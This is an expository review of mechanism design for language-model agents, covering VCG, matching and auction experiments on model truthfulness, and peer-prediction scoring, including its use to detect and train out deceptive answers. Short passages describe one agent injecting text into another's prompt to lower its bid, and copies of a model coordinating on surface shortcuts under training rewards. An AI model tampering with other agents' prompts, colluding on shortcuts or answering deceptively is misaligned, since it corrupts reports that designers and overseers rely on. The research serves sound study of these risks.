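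The lie therefore leaves the agent 5 points worse off. The thesis reaches the opposite conclusion because its payment formula has the wrong sign, so the agent receives 3 for harming the others instead of paying 3. With the correct sign, the lie never pays. Let D be the amount by which the agent prefers A to B under its current prompt, and α the amount by which the others together prefer A, which is negative if they prefer B. Lying changes the agent's payoff by

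$$-(D+\alpha).$$

VCG picks A after an honest report only if D + α is at least zero, so the change can't be positive. The argument also doesn't really depend on prompts, because an agent with a fixed valuation could submit the same false report. If the proof worked, it would refute VCG for human bidders too.

The standard proof that truthful reporting is an agent's best strategy under VCG requires only that the agent have the same valuation when it reports and when it gets the result. A prompt can supply that valuation as well as any other source can. But prompts can cause problems that VCG wasn't designed to solve. If a new instruction arrives after the agent has bid, the agent may win something it no longer wants. If the prompt misdescribes what the user wants, VCG gives the agent an incentive to report the wrong preferences.

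Other participants may also be able to change the prompt. Suppose two agents value an item at 90 and 65 in a second-price auction. If the first can slip text into the second's prompt that lowers its bid to 10, the first pays 10 instead of 65. VCG makes honesty the best choice for an agent's own report, but it doesn't stop an agent from tampering with another agent's report. In the thesis's main example, an institution, its regulators and its auditors all use one compliance assistant, and the institution benefits from supplying a lenient prompt when the regulators ask a question. No payment to the assistant would fix that, because the institution is effectively writing the regulators' reports.

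### Truthful rankings in matching markets

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, five agents applied for five places, which the prompt described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. The agents were copies of either GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The prompts explained the rules but didn't name the mechanism or mention whether it had a dominant strategy.

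Honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants under three of the five mechanisms:

- In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets their favorite remaining place.
- In deferred acceptance, each school provisionally keeps its best applicant, and rejected applicants move on to their next choice without losing any priority there.
- In top trading cycles, applicants trade the priorities that schools give them.

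Applicants can gain by lying under the other two mechanisms. In the Boston mechanism, admissions are final in each round, so an applicant who tries for a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) gives applicants better places than ordinary deferred acceptance but sometimes rewards a false ranking.

Agents were almost always truthful under random serial dictatorship (99–100%) and much less truthful under the Boston mechanism. For two sets of preferences taken from an experiment with people, the researchers could compare truthful rates directly, since they also reused that experiment's instructions:

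| Mechanism | Is honesty always best? | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| EADA | No | about 70% | 87% |

The models were more truthful than people under both mechanisms. They were also more truthful under the mechanism where honesty is always the best strategy, while people were more truthful under the other one.

Gemini's truthful rate under top trading cycles was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under EADA, even though an agent can never gain by lying under top trading cycles. Two experiments with people found rates of 56–72% and 87–96%, so Gemini had no clear advantage over them.

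The researchers suspect that complicated rules are the cause, since top trading cycles and EADA have the most complex procedures and random serial dictatorship has one of the simplest. They couldn't tell whether agents misunderstood the rules or looked too hard for a clever strategy. The five mechanisms also differ in many ways besides complexity, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described school or nursery admissions, although the rules and preferences were identical.

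### Truthful bids in sealed auctions

Auctions also show the size of agents' errors, because a bid can miss the true value by any amount. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents bid for one item in a sealed-bid VCG auction, which for a single item is the same as a second-price auction. As the bidder with the highest value, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly that value in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 when its value was 90.

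As the researchers conclude, a mechanism's incentive guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the behavior of models, but the smaller model's errors probably didn't reduce its payoff. If the other agents bid their values of 40 and 65, any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. The 30 trials also seem to have repeated the same question, with the winner's value at 90 each time.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew new values between 0 and 49 for each auction and told three bidders to maximize their expected profit. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's bids differed from its values by 8.7% of the average value, Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 9.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 3.0%. The researchers estimate a difference of 5.6% for people, based on published summaries of earlier experiments. The difference was 55% for the small model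 Llama-3-8B and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group. Bidders that saw the results of earlier auctions showed no meaningful learning.

People mostly bid too much in these auctions, but GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a likely reason in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but in a second-price auction it can only make the agent miss a profitable purchase. An agent that values an item at 40 and bids 35 loses to a rival that bids 37, when it could have bid 40, paid 37 and made a profit of 3.

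### Mechanisms with an obvious best strategy

To see why honesty is best in a sealed second-price auction, a bidder has to consider what the others might bid. Suppose it values an item at 40. An honest bid might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 50 might win at a price of 5 and earn 35. The bidder has to notice that a bid of 40 would also have won at a price of 5, and that bidding 50 instead changes the result only when the highest other bid is between 40 and 50, in which case it wins but pays more than the item is worth to it.

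In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps, and bidders decide at each step whether to stay. For a bidder who values the item at 40, leaving at 30 earns nothing, while staying until 40 can't lose money and staying beyond 40 can't make any. The bidder can therefore decide without predicting what others will do.

The economist Shengwu Li named this property *obvious strategy-proofness* in 2017. A mechanism has it if, wherever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that ascending auctions meet this condition but sealed second-price auctions don't. Yet standard theory treats the two as strategically equivalent when bidders' values are independent, according to *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), so any difference in play must come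 from how bidders understand them.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats using four models and values between 0 and 49 dollars. They didn't tell bidders in the clock auction when rivals left. The table shows the average bid or exit price minus the true value, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
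| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock helped GPT-4o and Gemma a lot and Gemini only a little. Claude's sealed bids missed the true value by about two dollars on average, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors offset each other in its average.

For matching, the researchers replaced the full ranking in deferred acceptance with a series of questions, such as whether a given school was the student's favorite among those left. This version is obviously strategy-proof for some patterns of school priorities, including those used in the experiment. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, and Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions. Claude made 16 in 194, even though it only had to identify its favorite school from the values in its prompt. These rates can't be compared directly with errors in full rankings, so it's unclear how much the change of format helped.

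Obvious strategy-proofness may also explain less of the clock auction's advantage than it seems to. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the result. This format is still a sealed-bid auction and isn't obviously strategy-proof, but it closed about half of the gap in truthful bidding between the sealed and clock formats.

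Changing only the explanation can help models as well. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed bid but added a short explanation of what happens if the agent wins or loses, including that its bid doesn't set the price. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29, or to $1.95 with a shorter explanation of the same point. Both effects narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold after correction for all twenty prompts tested. In ordinary deferred acceptance, telling students that a rejection only sends them to their next choice reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%.

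More thinking in general didn't have this effect. Prompting models to consider the worst case for each bid didn't detectably improve their bids, and when they were prompted to think about their opponents, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93.

An explanation also takes much less computation than a clock auction. With the 50-cent steps in these experiments, an agent with a value of $40 has to decide about 80 times whether to stay. GPT-5-mini never finished a clock auction in Shah and colleagues' experiments because it stated the best strategy instead of going through the steps. Its sealed bids were almost perfect anyway, so a clock auction could not have improved them much. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made errors and note that stronger ones leave less room for improvement.

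*The Deterministic Horizon* recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as a replacement for VCG when preferences depend on prompts. These mechanisms can't fix unstable preferences, because they are also strategy-proof in the ordinary sense and rely on the same notion of a true valuation. A clock auction may make things worse, since the prompt can change between decisions, and the thesis's own upper limit on errors caused by prompts grows with the number of decisions. Its estimate that GPT-4 would depart from honest play at most about 16% of the time comes mainly from the model's mistakes in other strategy games, not from tests of these mechanisms.

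### Reasoning, recall or habit

Models that tell the truth in these experiments might be working out their payoffs, remembering a textbook result or following a habit of honesty from training. Each would lead to different behavior under a new mechanism. A model that works out its payoffs should be honest whenever honesty maximizes its payoff and it can do the calculation, but it will also exploit any flaw in the mechanism. A model that relies on memory might do badly under a mechanism that no textbook covers, such as WALLA or Audited Pivot Scoring. A model with a habit of honesty could stay honest even under badly designed payments, at least until further training rewarded something else.

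Habit can't be the whole explanation. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the equilibrium bid in these experiments is two thirds of the bidder's value. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's bids differed from this by 0.08% on average. With a value of 40, it would therefore bid about 40 in a second-price auction and about 27 in a first-price one. Applicants under the Boston mechanism also lied often and usually got a better place or the same one. Models also inflate their confidence when that gets them selected, as the previous section described.

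A habit of honesty might still matter in only some of these tasks. Ranking schools is close to answering a question about one's preferences, but bidding 27 for an item isn't a claim that it is worth 27.

The matching experiments provide some direct evidence of recall, since agents named mechanisms and dominant strategies in their written reasoning although the prompts mentioned neither. GPT-5-mini's behavior in the clock auction also looks like recall, and the two-thirds rule for first-price auctions is a textbook result too.

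The Boston mechanism offers the best evidence that models reason about payoffs, because the most profitable lie depends on everyone's preferences in that market. But the familiar advice not to waste a first choice on a school that is out of reach would also have helped. Under EADA, where useful lies are harder to find, agents that lied often ended up worse off. They were apparently trying to gain but couldn't work out how.

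Asking models to explain themselves won't settle the question, because their plans predict their bids but are much weaker evidence of what causes those bids. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, when a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it. The short explanation of why honest bidding is safe improved bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The instruction to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but did not detectably improve bids.

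A better test would change the payoffs while keeping the rules familiar. Suppose the winner of an auction pays the average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. With three bidders and values spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium bid is 80% of the bidder's value, or 32 for a value of 40. A model that reasons well should bid close to 32, while one that applies a memorized rule should bid 40 if the rule is for second-price auctions, or about 27 if it is for first-price auctions.

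Habitual honesty would also produce a bid of 40, so the experimenter needs a second comparison to separate it from recall. One option is to keep the payoffs fixed but ask some agents to state what the item is worth to them and others to choose a number. Habitual honesty should mainly affect the agents asked to state a value.

None of the experiments above makes both comparisons. The closest is a version of the second-price auction in which Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, without the phrase "second-highest". If recall had been keeping bids truthful, removing the phrase might have made them less truthful. The average error was $3.55, compared with $3.20 with the phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these models weren't bidding truthfully even with the phrase, so there was little recall to disrupt. The same test would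 be more informative with a model like GPT-5-mini, whose bids are almost exactly truthful under the usual description.

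## How can truth be rewarded when nobody can check the answer?

In the auction experiments, the researchers knew each agent's true value, but someone who pays agents to grade essays or label a million images usually has only their reports to judge them by. *Peer prediction* pays each agent according to how its report relates statistically to other agents' reports. This can make honesty an equilibrium, but agents may earn just as much, or more, by coordinating on something other than the truth.

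Suppose two agents read the same essay and each decides whether it should pass. Each says "yes" to half of all essays, and when both read carefully they agree 80% of the time. A simple rule would give each agent one point when they agree. If the other agent is honest, an agent earns 0.8 points on average by reporting its true judgment and 0.2 by reporting the opposite. But if both always write "yes", each earns one point per essay without reading anything.

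### Scoring the prediction that a report implies

Paying for agreement can fail to reward truth even when everyone else is honest. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) describe a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of customers and a bad one 45%. A customer who dislikes the product should still expect the next customer to like it with 54% probability. If she earns a point for matching the next review, she does better by claiming that she liked it.

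One solution is to turn each customer's report into a prediction of what another customer will report. If the first customer reports a bad experience, the organiser calculates a 54% chance that the second will report a good one. If she reports a good experience, the chance is 71%. Once the second customer reports, the organiser scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an unhappy customer expects −0.69 points if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to do this calculation herself, but she has to trust the organiser to do it correctly.

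Honesty is then a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that lying lowers an agent's expected score if the others are honest. If forming an opinion takes effort, the organiser can scale up all the scores until the effort is worthwhile.

The organiser has to know how common good products are and how good and bad products appear to customers, and the customers have to share these beliefs. Extra information can also weaken the incentive to report truthfully. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a mixed review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She may want to adjust her own report so that the organiser's prediction matches her guess. They suggest asking her separately for her own opinion and for her guess about theirs.

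Customers can still score higher by all agreeing blindly than by all being honest. If every customer always reports a good experience, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. No customer gains by being the only honest one. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) describes an online experiment with this kind of payment in which participants coordinated on the best-paid reports.

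### Asking agents what the others will say

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, works without a known prior. Each agent gives its own answer and also predicts how the other agents' answers will be distributed. A proper scoring rule rewards the prediction. The answer itself earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of agents who gave this answer}}{\text{share that agents predicted}},$$

where the predicted share is a geometric average. If 40% of agents answer "yes" and the average prediction was 30%, each "yes" earns 0.29 points. An answer therefore pays well when it is more common than people expected, even if it is a minority answer.

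Miller and colleagues' example shows why this rewards honesty. An unhappy customer expects 46% of the others to be unhappy too, but she knows happy customers will predict only 29%. She therefore thinks "unhappy" is probably more common than the group predicts, which makes it her best answer.

The same idea can help with aggregation. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, gives the well-known example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because the city is big and famous. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg can often guess that others will get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than the group predicts. An aggregator can therefore choose "no" by looking for the answer that is more popular than predicted.

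Prelec's guarantee is stronger than Miller and colleagues'. In his mechanism, honesty is an equilibrium, and the agents earn more in total from it than from any other equilibrium, except those where they consistently relabel their answers. Schoenebeck and Yu call such mechanisms *strongly truthful*. But the proof requires an unlimited number of agents with similar beliefs, and later versions for small groups mostly lost the guarantee that honesty earns the most.

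### Comparing answers across many questions

Asking for predictions is unnecessary if agents answer many similar questions. The mechanism in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) pays each agent for agreeing with another agent on a shared question, minus the agreement expected by chance. It estimates chance agreement from how often each agent says "yes" on questions the two don't share.

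In the grading example, two honest agents agree on 80% of essays and would agree on 50% by chance, so each earns 0.3 points per essay. If both always write "yes", they agree on every essay, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Agents who answer by tossing a coin also earn nothing, even if the coin is biased. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium and that agents earn no more in any other equilibrium. They assume that every question has a right answer and only two options, and that agents who make an effort are right at least as often as they would be by guessing.

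When a question has more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact agreement is too narrow, because two graders who give an essay an A and a B may both have noticed that it is good. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) therefore rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than by chance, and subtracts the same reward computed on unrelated questions. Honesty is again an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. It also earns a strictly higher reward than answering without looking at the question.

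This doesn't always stop small lies. Suppose that when one grader gives an A or a B, A and B each become more likely than usual from the other grader, and C becomes less likely. A grader who thinks an essay deserves an A then earns just as much by writing B. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), this can't happen if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other agent's answers. The designer also has to know that pattern. Shnayder and colleagues have a version that learns it from the reports, but honesty is then only approximately best.

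Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism needs no knowledge of the pattern. The designer splits the shared questions into two batches and counts, for each batch, how often each combination of answers occurs. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. For yes-or-no questions, a table's determinant is

$$(\text{both yes})\times(\text{both no})-(\text{yes, no})\times(\text{no, yes}).$$

In the grading example, each agent says "yes" half the time. Both say "yes" on 0.4 of the questions, both say "no" on 0.4, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs on 0.1, so the determinant is 0.15. The expected payment for honest agents is 0.15² = 0.0225, leaving out a factor for the number of questions. If one agent changes half of its "no" answers to "yes", the determinant falls to 0.075 and the expected payment to a quarter of that amount. If it always says "yes", both the determinant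 and the expected payment are zero.

Misreporting multiplies the table by a matrix whose determinant lies between −1 and 1, so it can never increase the expected payment, whatever the other agent does. As Han and colleagues note, this makes honesty a dominant strategy, which is rare in peer prediction. But it is only weakly dominant, because other strategies can earn just as much. An agent that always swaps "yes" and "no" earns the same 0.0225, even if the other agent is honest, because squaring the determinant removes the minus sign. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, that agent would lose 0.3 points per essay.

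These mechanisms depend on the questions being similar. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. If the designer pools data from all topics and learns that reviewers usually agree, the reviewer knows this is wrong for her paper and may do better by lying.

Most of these guarantees also assume that agents are risk-neutral. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) aims for multi-task scores where honesty improves the whole distribution of payments, so that honesty remains best for any agent that prefers a larger payment to a smaller one.

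### One question, three agents

Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanisms work for a single question and don't require the designer to know the prior. They use three agents. The *target* and the *source* each answer the question, and the *expert* predicts the target's answer both before and after seeing the source's. The expert receives a logarithmic score for each prediction. In one version, the target receives the improvement in score from the first prediction to the second. The designer picks at random which of the two answering agents is the target, so both have a reason to be honest.

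Suppose the expert hasn't read the essay but knows that careful graders agree 80% of the time. It first gives "yes" a 50% chance. If the source says "yes", it raises this to 80%. The target earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if it also says "yes" and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it says "no". An honest target therefore expects

$$0.8\ln 1.6+0.2\ln 0.4\approx 0.193.$$

This number is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. It is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Mutual information is useful here because distorting either answer can't increase it, a result called the data-processing inequality. If both agents always write "yes", the expert predicts "yes" with certainty both times, so the prediction doesn't improve and the target earns 0. If only the target swaps its answers, it loses 0.64 on average.

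Both mechanisms are strongly truthful if the agents have a common prior and the source's answer gives the expert new information. The version that pays the target also requires the logarithmic score. Schoenebeck and Yu give a three-answer example where, under the Brier score, the target earns 0.088 by being honest and 0.099 by reporting answer 1 as answer 2.

### Why a consistent relabelling earns as much as the truth

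If both graders swap "yes" and "no", they still agree on 80% of essays and the two answers remain equally common, so the mutual information is still 0.193. The expert learns to predict the swapped answers, and neither grader gains by returning to honest labels while the other keeps swapping.

If 90% of essays deserve to pass and graders are honest, their reports have the same statistics as when 10% deserve to pass and graders swap their answers. A mechanism based only on these reports and designed without knowing the true pass rate (a prior-free mechanism) must therefore pay the same in both cases. A designer who knew that 90% of essays deserved to pass could suspect swapping if graders passed only 10%. Han and colleagues cite a proof that no prior-free mechanism can rule out this kind of relabelling.

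Schoenebeck and Yu call these equilibria unnatural, since agents have to do the same work as honest ones and also coordinate on a code. Language models have learned what "yes" means from ordinary text, which probably makes a deliberate swap even less likely. A swap could still happen by mistake if two graders both read a 1-to-5 scale backwards. Checking a few answers would expose the error.

### A cheap signal that pays better than the truth

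The problem is more serious when agents can all see some other feature of the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student can notice an essay's length, formatting or grammatical errors at a glance. Suppose both graders write "yes" whenever the essay has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. They always agree, and each answer is still equally common, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693. This is the most that any pair of yes-or-no answers can earn, and more than three times what the graders earn by answering truthfully.

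The other payments have the same weakness. The table shows what each agent can expect in the grading example.

| Payment | Both honest | Both always "yes" | Both swap labels | Both use the word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Determinant | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.693 |

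It is also an equilibrium for both graders to use the word count. If one does, the other's honest judgements are unrelated to its answers and earn no more than chance. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it multiplies both columns by the same factor.

This is consistent with the theorems above, which assume that each agent has only one piece of information about each question, so that any report is either that information or a distorted version of it. Gao and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that no mechanism that works without a known prior can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. For any two kinds of information that a mechanism can elicit, it rewards one at least as much as the other, and nothing in the reports shows whether that is the one the designer wants. If the wanted information also takes effort to get, there are always situations where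 every agent would prefer to report the information that takes less effort.

The theorem proves that such situations exist, not that agents will always end up in them. Two honest graders have no individual reason to switch, because a grader that starts counting words while the other stays honest earns 0 instead of 0.193. Gao and colleagues also report that people answered honestly in some experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

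Language models may coordinate more easily than people. Two agents that receive the same text can both base their reports on its length, tone or first letter without communicating. Models trained on similar data are also likely to make similar associations, such as between confident prose and correct answers. They share many false beliefs too, and peer prediction rewards these just as it rewards shared knowledge.

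If the payments serve as training rewards, this can happen without any agent planning it. The protection against one grader switching alone may also disappear when both graders are copies of one model, because each update changes both. If an update makes both copies rely slightly more on some surface feature, they may agree more often and earn higher rewards. Further training would then strengthen the habit. A later section covers the separate problem of deliberate coalitions.

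One remedy is to reward agents only for the information their reports share beyond what a shortcut provides. Lu and colleagues, who design payments for written reviews, note that two reviews of a paper can resemble each other because both repeat its terms. One of their mechanisms rewards a review for how much it helps predict another review beyond what a synopsis of the paper, such as the abstract, already does. In the grading example, the designer would calculate mutual information separately for essays with even and odd word counts. Graders who use the word count would then earn 0, while honest graders would still earn 0.193 if their judgements are unrelated to the word count. However, this method removes only the shortcuts that the designer thought of.

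### What occasional checks can do

A designer can usually check a few answers, for example by having a teaching assistant mark some of the essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a tiny chance of being compared with a trusted, honest agent makes full effort and honesty "essentially the only" equilibrium of their mechanism.

This works against agents that always write "yes". They earn nothing, so any small reward for honesty is an improvement once the designer scales up the payments to cover the effort. It doesn't work against strategies that already earn a lot. If graders have a 1% chance of being compared with a trusted grader, two that swap their labels still have an expected score of 0.294 points each, and two that use the word count have an expected score of 0.495 each. If only one of the two switches to honesty, its expected score falls to −0.294 in the first case and 0.003 in the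 second.

Gao and colleagues therefore ask how many essays a designer has to check, and whether peer prediction reduces that number. They compare two schemes that both pay for agreement with a trusted grader on the checked essays. On the rest, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount regardless of the answer.

Suppose reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03 points to a grader, and a checked answer earns an average of 0.3 points if the grader read the essay and zero if it used the word count. Under the fixed-payment scheme, reading is worthwhile if the probability p of a check satisfies 0.3p > 0.03, so checking slightly more than 10% of essays is enough. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because the other graders' reports don't affect the payment.

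Now suppose that graders earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment on the unchecked essays instead. Honest graders expect 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27 points per essay. Graders that use the word count expect 0.5(1 − p), which is higher unless the designer checks at least 46% of the essays. Peer prediction has made the problem harder, because the designer now has to check enough essays to offset the reward for coordinating on the word count.

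Larger payments widen the gap between the two schemes. If the designer doubles every payment, the fixed-payment scheme needs checks on just over 5% of essays, while the other scheme needs checks on 43%. The other scheme always needs checks on at least 40% of essays, however large the payments are.

Gao and colleagues prove that making honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward takes at least as many checks as making it a dominant strategy through checks alone. Their general proof assumes a condition that held for every mechanism they knew of that needs no prior. They also mention that a system with fixed payments for unchecked work performed well over three years in a large university class.

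The comparison depends on how much a designer worries about bad equilibria, because a designer who is confident that agents will settle on honesty can use peer prediction with no checks. Gao and colleagues also assume that payments cost the designer nothing, which is true of grades and training rewards but not of money. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that random checking wastes too much effort at the scale of crowdsourcing. Checking even 5% of a million essays would mean 50,000 checks. Larger payments would allow fewer checks but make each grader's income less predictable, as with the random audits described earlier.

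### Learning how the agents' answers are related

Checks can also replace the known prior in Miller and colleagues' original method. Han and colleagues use checks to start a mechanism that learns over many rounds how agents' answers are related and adjusts its payments as it learns.

The cheapest payment that rewards honest work depends on how accurate the agents are. In one example, two agents label pictures as cats or tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture costs 0.1 points. If the designer knows these figures, the cheapest suitable payment is 5/32 of a point for agreeing and −5/32 for disagreeing. Honest agents agree 82% of the time, so they earn 0.1 points on average, which covers their cost. But if the agents are right only 80% of the time, they earn 0.056 and have no reason to look. Payments of 1 and −1 would work for any accuracy from about 66% to 100%, but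 at 90% accuracy they cost the designer 0.64 points per answer instead of 0.1.

In Han and colleagues' mechanism, the designer first buys true labels and pays agents for matching them. These reports give a first estimate of how often each pair of answers occurs together. The designer then stops buying labels and pays agents according to other agents' reports, with a safety margin large enough that honesty remains the best strategy even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, and after each one the designer updates the estimate and reduces the margin.

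They prove that, with high probability, honesty stays an equilibrium in every round. The total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents times the square root of the number of rounds, so the overpayment per round shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, any other mechanism that keeps agents honest must overpay by nearly as much.

In a simulation with three agents, three possible labels and a million rounds, honesty earned more than every alternative tested in all 1,000 runs. The simulated agents were always honest, and the researchers calculated what they would have earned by lying, so the simulation tests the payment rule but not how agents would behave under it. The first phase took around 100,000 rounds, and in each one the researchers bought a true label at ten times an agent's cost of looking. In theory, this phase can grow extremely slowly as the number of rounds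 rises, but 100,000 true labels is a lot for a method meant for answers nobody can check.

The guarantee still depends on the other agents being honest. Han and colleagues require that an agent can't expect to profit by reporting without looking, but they model laziness as a random guess unrelated to the other agents' reports. This leaves out lazy agents that base their reports on the same easily computed signal. In the example with cats and tigers, two agents that label each picture by whether its file size is even or odd would always agree and earn 5/32 of a point each, while honest agents would only break even.

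## Does peer prediction work on language models?

A peer-prediction score could make language models' reports more truthful in two ways. It could *filter* reports that models have already written, by giving the honest ones higher scores. It could also act as an *incentive*, so that models write more honest reports because these score higher. Both uses require a score that separates good reports from bad ones, and an incentive also requires models that change their reports in response to the score, either through training or by working out which reports score well. The theorems are about incentives, but most of the experiments on language models test filtering.

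### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turn Schoenebeck and Yu's three-agent mechanism into a score for written answers. The models under evaluation, called participants, take turns as source and target, and a separate model acts as the expert. Here the source is the one that earns the improvement in the expert's prediction. For each target t and expert j, source s earns

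$$\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t).$$

The expert never has to decide which answer is right.

In practice, the expert reads three earlier questions with the answers of two students, Alice and Bob, and then a fourth question with only Alice's answer. The program records the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, then repeats this without Alice's answers. The answers include the participants' reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning affects these probabilities far more than the final answer does. A source might therefore also gain by writing in the same style as the target.

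Qiu and colleagues explain in their slides on the method why this should favour well-informed answers. As in the Philadelphia example, someone who knows the right answer can often guess the common mistake, but people who make that mistake have no reason to predict the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they hold the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honesty is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Like the earlier theorems, this one doesn't cover the case where all participants base their answers on some surface feature of the question.

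The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they come independently from one population and don't differ too much. With enough participants (n) and experts (m), honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent expects to gain more than ε by lying. The condition is

$$m,n\ge\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\Big(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\Big),$$

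where I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose a question has four options and no agent ever gives an option less than a 1% chance, even after seeing another agent's answer. I₀ and L₀ are then each about 4.6 at most. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,600 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. Small groups may still work, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem gives no assurance that they do.

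### Undoing training in deception

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal. They first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions from mathematics, science, law and other subjects, with one copy prompted to deceive, and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Training the weakened model on 120,000 of these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

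The expert was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size of the participants. The researchers also tried training on ratings from a judge instead, a model that rates each answer from 1 to 10. This recovered less accuracy, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, roughly fifty times as large as the expert.

This experiment changed a model's behaviour, but it only partly tests the incentive. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair. The researchers had fixed the pairs beforehand, so the model couldn't try a new kind of answer and see how it scored. Three of the four participants were honest, so the model probably learned mostly by imitating honest answers that had been selected by score.

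The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the score seems better at repairing a dishonest model than at improving an honest one. A harder test would have several models write new answers after every update and train all of them on the resulting scores. This would match the theorems more closely and show whether the models gradually learn the same shortcut.

### Why a weaker expert can work better

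In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues left the models unchanged and tested how well the scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores separated the two groups better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

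Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant makes little difference. For example, an honest source that raises a strong expert's probability for the target's answer from 80% to 90% scores 0.12, while the same source scores 1.10 if it raises a weak expert's probability from 20% to 60%. A deceptive source can also mislead the weak expert more, so it loses more points.

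The scores might have measured only how similar an answer was to the majority's. A test of this possibility used three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and weaker experts still did better.

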